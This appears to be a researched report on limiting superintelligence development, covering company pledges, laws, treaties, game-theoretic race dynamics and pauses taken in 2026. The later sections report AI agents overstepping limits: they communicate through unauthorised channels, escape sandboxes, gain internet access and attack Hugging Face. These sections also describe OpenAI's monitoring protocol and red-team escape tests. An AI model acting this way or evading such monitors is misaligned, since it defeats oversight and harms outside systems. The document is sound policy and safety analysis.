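# Prospects for limiting superintelligence development by company pledge, law or treaty

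## What would be limited, and why a developer hesitates to stop alone

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Treaty drafts also call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform those tasks at about human level. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues noted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that many AI companies openly aim to surpass people at every cognitive task. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants this work halted. In 2026 some of the same companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, began to ask for ways to slow the work down. The proposals now range from one company delaying one model to a worldwide ban.

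### What a limit acts on

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The two most important here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These companies build a model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which they run a very large body of data through the model and adjust its weights, the internal numbers it learns, until general abilities appear. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The company may then use the finished model in its own research for some time before selling access to it. A limit can therefore apply when pre-training starts, when internal use starts, or at release, and a rule that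 covers only release would still let the company train the model and use it internally.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10²⁴, or roughly four and five times that limit. A developer can calculate the FLOP before a run begins, which makes the measure practical for a legal limit. But it is a poor guide to a model's ability, because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same FLOP each year.

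The alternative is a capability threshold, which requires safeguards once tests show that a model has certain abilities. This targets the abilities people worry about, but it depends on tests keeping up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

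### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Those abilities matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. Nobody has reported full self-improvement, in which no human takes part, but partial self-improvement is well under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment based on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If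 that continues, there will be less time to study each generation of models even as misjudging them becomes more dangerous, and a limit that takes years to negotiate may come too late.

Researchers disagree about the size of the effect, even within METR. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Staff estimates are higher, with a median of about four times in a March poll of 130 research employees and up to twelve times in informal Slack polls in October. METR treated the Slack answers as very weak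 evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size, question wording and framing of a survey in an Anthropic risk report.

METR's own estimate of a factor of two is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Much of the estimate rests on a benchmark index of tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either would inflate the result. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

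What Anthropic told the public is also disputed. Its August report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version, derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold does little to limit development if the company and its reviewers cannot agree on whether the company has passed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's fairly reassuring understanding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of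 training. People still direct that work, with a great deal of help from AI.

### Four kinds of limit

Limits differ first in whom they bind, and the simplest is one a company places on itself. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company planned to use the time for security and alignment (making AI behave as its makers intend), WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic chose the terms and will decide whether it has met them, and no outsider can hold it to the date.

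Companies can also make a joint pledge. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement would cover far more of the frontier than one company's pledge, but no court would enforce it. Competitors who agree to slow their work may also break antitrust law, and Amodei wants the United States government to grant an exemption, as Infobae noted in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

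A state can bind every developer within its reach by law. Amodei's November essay set out principles for such a law. One is that a developer must wait about 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator extends the period, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The two rules are nearly the same in content, but the law would also let an official refuse permission and make competitors wait. It would add no constraint on developers in other countries.

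The remaining option is a treaty, in which states bind each other. Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that tracks AI chips, inspects their use and responds to breaches with measures ranging from sanctions to disrupting a project. Only a treaty could cover the whole frontier, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Anthropic described the same trade-off between feasibility and effect. One laboratory can pause at once, but doing so accomplishes much less than a joint stop and mainly changes who is in front.

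### A slower pace, a pause and a prohibition

People who call for a "slowdown" may want different things. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier progress so that safety work keeps up. Amodei said explicitly that training would continue. Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*.

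A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or release. Unlike pacing, it needs a defined start and end. Anthropic argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. A prohibition has no end date and forbids the development of superintelligence until stated conditions hold, such as broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues think the prohibition they propose might last for decades, though it would leave present AI applications in use.

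The aims are easy to confuse because one act can serve more than one of them. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small pause, since it holds back the start of one training run, but its purpose is pacing, and smaller research runs continue. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei rejected a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Similarly, the 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who wants a prohibition could fairly object that a developer who paces its work still reaches superintelligence.

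### The race problem

The employees also identified the obstacle, which is intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Short leads add to the pressure. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Commercial rivalry has overridden self-restraint before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max.

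Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show the trap simply. Two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

**Illustrative table 1: winning the race is a prize**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

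If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither goodwill nor a promise without a penalty helps.

Now change one thing. The winner may lose control of what it builds, so racing alone is worth only 2.

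**Illustrative table 2: the winner may lose control**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B slows. A's average payoff from slowing is 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, and from racing it is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Slowing is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > ½. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides would prefer that both slow, but they can still end up racing if each thinks the other is more likely to race than to slow.

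The threshold of one half depends on the invented numbers. If racing alone is worth 2.5, A needs to be more than two-thirds sure that B will stop. If it is worth 3 or more, no degree of confidence is enough, and A is effectively back in the situation shown in the first table.

Much of the disagreement over limits concerns that one cell. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the first table reflects the same view. Scher and colleagues start from the opposite view, a 2025 book's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If that is right, racing is worth nothing to anyone, whether one developer races or all do, and slowing is the better choice at any *p* above zero. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* instead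 disputes the 3 for slowing together. It treats the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and argues that drastic measures against it could make matters much worse, which would make the 3 far too high.

Amodei's position draws on both tables. He fears loss of control, but he also holds that good choices can make the risks very small, and he will not accept a slowdown larger than the American lead over China, a condition that Qubit described in *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). The condition makes sense in the second table because a developer with a lead does not fall straight to 0 when it slows alone. If slowing alone is worth 0.5 while the lead lasts, the required confidence drops from one half to one third. That may be why one company can delay by six weeks but not by two years. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *On Dario’s Second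 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race, which in the terms used here means that *p* depends partly on what the company itself does.

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement, can change *p*, the chance A assigns to B slowing. Suppose A puts that chance at 40%. In the second table, slowing is then worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races. If inspection raises A's estimate to 70%, slowing is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, so A slows, though neither side's preferences have changed. In the first table, inspection alone doesn't change A's choice, because racing is worth 4 and slowing 3 even when A is certain that B has slowed. Slowing becomes the better choice there, whatever B does, if a breach is sure to bring a penalty of more than 1 point.

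Anthropic has described itself as a player in the second table, one that expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also thinks a pause will be hard to verify, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

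## What each developer says it would slow down or stop for

Anthropic has predicted that it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later promised that the company would stop, whether or not its rivals did, if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Other developers have set their own conditions, some in company documents and others only in a single remark by an executive. Nearly all leave the developer to judge whether the condition has arisen.

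### Anthropic and the race to the top

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also argued that holding back would either deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

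The case for Anthropic in particular to build AI rests on what Amodei calls the race to the top. A company adopts a safety practice and publishes it so that competitors can copy it. The practice also attracts recruits who care about safety, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The leading company has the most influence on the others, but he admits that it also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

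Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI then made the same promise. This is the best recent evidence that developers copy each other's good practices. Delays in training should spread less easily, because a company that copies one loses time against its competitors, whereas admitting evaluators mainly means giving up some secrecy and convenience.

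Zvi Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise whichever practice helps them fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what draws people there. His more serious objection is that the argument doesn't show that Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less strongly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objected to letting him set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

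Amodei accepts pacing but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. In a parenthesis to the third reason, he promises to stop if that belief changes. This is the closest thing Anthropic has to a stopping rule that doesn't depend on anyone else, but it would be hard to apply. It falls short of the company's own standard for a credible pause because the only trigger is a change in Anthropic's beliefs. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change them, and no outsider can declare that the condition has been met. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would notice if it could not.

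Amodei's condition for slowing down is that capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, and he thinks this is already true of the whole industry. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He changed his view in 2026 because AI was playing a growing part in building AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

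Anthropic accepted evaluators and delayed its next training run unilaterally. For larger steps, it wants rules that also bind its competitors, and the joint pledge and the law that Amodei proposed are meant to do this. In September he also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes his view that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

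### OpenAI, from an inspectorate to a refusal

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it would try to build safe AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would remove one competitor without slowing AGI development. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that society could not stop AGI development forever and should not want to, because the potential gains were so large.

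A few months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. Smaller projects would not need licences or audits.

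The same three authors thought that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult. It was getting cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying, so a stop would need something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Yet they also supported an agency that would track computing power and energy use around the world. The two positions are compatible if the agency has to watch only the few largest projects, since a permanent stop would have to cover smaller and smaller ones as costs fell. But falling costs would eventually be a problem for the agency too, because a project below its threshold could one day be dangerous.

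In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) foresaw periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He also gave the spread of power as a reason to build AI, saying he would rather see it in the hands of as many people as possible than under the control of a few companies. That September he endorsed pacing but added that it did not mean stopping. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a project is safe enough to proceed, before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model substantially more capable.

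On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that human control is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the statement as saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control, so alignment alone would not satisfy them. They proposed a ceiling on capability that could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

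OpenAI now accepts "never" as a possible answer, which is a real change from its 2023 position. How much this restrains the company depends on who decides whether a project surrenders control. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, Altman gave the United Nations Security Council a stricter test in September: developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A developer in doubt would not train under that rule, but under Amodei's promise it would carry on until it became convinced that safety was out of reach. Altman's rule is more cautious on paper, but for now OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is strong enough.

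OpenAI asks every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment, and it complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It does not make its own first steps conditional on theirs. Altman said in September that companies need neither new legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin, and that international coordination was the clearest case for government help. He also sees competition as a danger to the commitment itself, and says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that companies must allow for competitive pressure to avoid gradually handing control to AI, whether by accident or on purpose.

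### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has come closest to agreeing to a pause that would apply to every company. In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai planned protests outside AI companies' offices to ask each company to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world did the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, the group spared Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis, its founder and chief executive at the time, had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not include an explicit commitment.

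It is unclear how far Hassabis's answer commits Google. He gave it informally, and in August he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported. In an internal memo quoted in NDTV Profit's *Demis Hassabis To Step Down As Google DeepMind CEO*, he called AGI "close at hand" and said it was critical to get the next steps right together. He has since worked on a standards body that would be run jointly by government and industry. The Tribune's commentary *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that such a body would give the companies too much influence over their own oversight.

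Google meanwhile kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gives as a reason to slow down. None of this breaks Hassabis's condition, since the other companies had not stopped either. Google also had a commercial reason to hurry. In August it was still late with a model planned for June, and its shares fell 4% on the day of the leadership change. A company that investors think is behind has little to gain from slowing down unless the leaders slow down too.

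Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is the clearest dissenter among the American developers. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). In July 2025 he wrote that he wants to bring what he calls personal superintelligence to everyone. On his view, each company can hold back a model that has a problem, so Meta needs nothing from its rivals. This only deals with faults that a developer finds in its own product, and so doesn't address Amodei's worry that the whole field is moving too fast for anyone to find the faults in time.

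Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but did not set a condition under which xAI would slow down or stop. Homeland Security Newswire took the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk as a sign of concern across the industry. Musk's endorsement is weak evidence that xAI would slow down, because he founded the company in 2023, the same year he signed a public call for a pause.

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes his aim of a "humanist superintelligence" that works in the service of people. In December 2025, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape the company's control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in September 2026.

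All four companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. Each signatory promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. The signatories set those thresholds themselves, and no court enforces them.

### Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese laboratories

Sutskever, who helped write OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority, left the company in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The founders announced that their only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that they would raise capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They hoped that selling nothing in the meantime would protect the work from commercial pressure. Their plan implies that they would stop if safety fell behind, but they did not say how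 they would measure this, and they asked nothing of rivals.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, was the only Chinese firm among the first sixteen signatories in Seoul, so it has accepted the same stopping condition as the large American developers. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named AGI as the goal and offered no condition for stopping. He defended publishing models openly, arguing in part that secrecy had not kept others from catching up with OpenAI. Open publication makes a later stop harder, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it.

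Zhipu's signature is some evidence that a Chinese company will pledge to accept a limit. This matters for Amodei's argument about authoritarian states, in which he assumes that Chinese developers would continue while American ones paused. Whether Zhipu would keep its pledge while its competitors raced is as uncertain as it is for the American signatories.

### Would they accept a pause that bound everyone?

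Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question the writer Scott Alexander had already asked. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would still say no and, if so, asks him to say it openly.

If China and everyone else also stopped, and inspectors could confirm it, Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first would no longer be a reason against pausing. His other two reasons would still apply. A universal pause would delay cures, and it would be unnecessary if developers can already build AI safely at a moderate pace.

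In both of the illustrative payoff tables above, each developer gets 3 when both slow down and 1 when both race. Each would therefore welcome an agreement that truly bound the other, even where it would be tempted to cheat. The obstacle is coordination, which inspection and penalties can remove. But suppose a developer values a shared pause at only 0.5, because it expects to lose years of medical progress for very little extra safety. It would prefer that both race, and would reject the agreement even if compliance were certain. Because it disagrees about the aim, better inspection would not win it over. Someone would have to change its mind, or a government would have to overrule it.

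Hassabis's informal answer puts him in the first group, and Zuckerberg's remarks suggest he belongs in the second. Anthropic is harder to place. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and it committed to helping build systems to verify that others had stopped. Five months later Amodei, its chief executive, called pausing undesirable and gave three reasons. Mowshowitz reads the first as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, which would be consistent with the June position. The other two are harder to reconcile with it.

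The developers' best reply is that the answer depends on how long the slowdown would last. Amodei thinks that the year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk, and he calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for research into what goes wrong. Someone who believes this can consistently favour a universal two-year slowdown and oppose an indefinite stop, because each further year would mean more lives lost and little added safety. But this position depends on how long the safety research will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard for an international agreement, and resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.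 If current models are as rich a source of insight as Amodei says, researchers could also keep studying them during a pause.

The benefits lost by stopping depend on how long the stop would last. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it unlikely that society would go an extremely long time without restarting something so valuable, though she offers this as a quick impression and says she may be missing something. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares pacing to driving a little more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison is fair only if developers cannot see where the danger lies, and Amodei believes that they can with careful testing.

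Developers can also reply that nobody is offering them a universal pause, so they have to act well without one. Alexander, who supports a global pause, argues similarly. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause probably won't happen, and without one, much of the remaining hope rests on frontier companies that take alignment seriously, so persuading them to stop alone would lose that hope. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no one followed. He also doubts that a promise to pause once others do is any easier to obtain than a pause, because keeping it would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

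That doubt applies to Anthropic's June position, and some critics think the company never expected to be tested on it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, said that Anthropic, ahead of its sale of shares, wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. A developer gives up nothing by agreeing to a universal pause while such a pause looks unlikely, so Hassabis's yes is also weak evidence. Paying for the means of verification, or publishing in advance what would count as evidence that others had stopped, would be harder to fake.

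**Stated conditions for stopping, to early December 2026**

| Developer | What would make it stop | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ceasing to believe that AI can be safe; it also expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do | Evaluators at every frontier company, binding law, limits agreed among democracies, coordination with China |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence that would surrender human control; no strong case that a system stays under control | The same commitment from every frontier laboratory, and shared safety standards |
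| Google DeepMind | Every other company stopping too (Hassabis, informally) | Participation in a joint public-private standards body |
| Meta | Risks above its own thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Nothing; Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown |
| xAI | Risks above its own thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Musk backs Amodei's call for the industry to slow down |
| Microsoft | A system that might run away from its makers (Suleyman) | No specific demand; Nadella welcomes deliberate pacing |
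| Safe Superintelligence | Safety falling behind capability, by implication | Nothing |
| Zhipu AI | Risks above its own thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Nothing beyond the shared commitments |
| DeepSeek | No condition in Liang's 2024 interview | Nothing |

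## Pledges and pauses by single companies

Few of these stated conditions have been tested in practice. The exceptions involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which both held back training or releases in 2026. Anthropic did so mostly after withdrawing a written promise to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to stop, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered models available at the time. Level 3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each level had its own requirements for security and release. Under the policy, Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities at regular steps during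 training. If a model reached that level before the required safeguards were ready, the company would pause the training of more powerful models until the safeguards were ready.

The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the United States government to act. Anthropic never announced a pause under either version, but the policy did lead it to apply the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

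Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It committed Anthropic to Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. METR's dispute with the company over its early-warning threshold concerns one of these reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

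Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors continued. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It had also found thresholds harder to apply than it expected in 2023, because tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed one. Some of the security required at the higher levels was probably impossible for any company to achieve without a government's help.

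The news site Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told Time that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods of assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could build gradually, with no single moment to raise alarm.

The condition about a lead is the weakest part of the new policy. Leads among American companies are usually short, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant one. The condition also does little to reassure rivals. In the assurance game described earlier, A slows only if it thinks B probably will too, and A has little reason to think so if B keeps the right to race whenever the race is close. Anthropic could answer that it was never going to keep a promise to slow down in a close race, so such a promise would not have reassured anyone for long.

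### OpenAI's pauses

Neither company stopped all its work at any point in 2026. They held back work ranging from one type of test to the start of a whole training run.

**Restraint by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026**

| Company | What it held back | When and for how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Judged too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra |
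| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Models reached outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given | The model exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests |
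| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | None; a higher standard adopted in advance |

The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, it came mainly from an internal research model about as large as its GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet, where they entered other organisations' systems. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used in training to run containers, the sealed-off environments in which a model runs code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

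According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each piece of work whether it could safely resume. A two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, but not to pre-training, and OpenAI acknowledged that some research continued.

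The second trigger was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI therefore held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones and looked for evidence that the models were aligned.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training and use of models with tools. Under the new arrangement, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.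 This stopping rule is small in scope, but it has a trigger and a deadline, and neither company has published a rule this specific for pausing training as a whole. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and suspended much of their internal use, a wider pause than the one in August. The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

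Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own configuration, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI said it had fixed these problems, and that no agent had found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the company's monitors.

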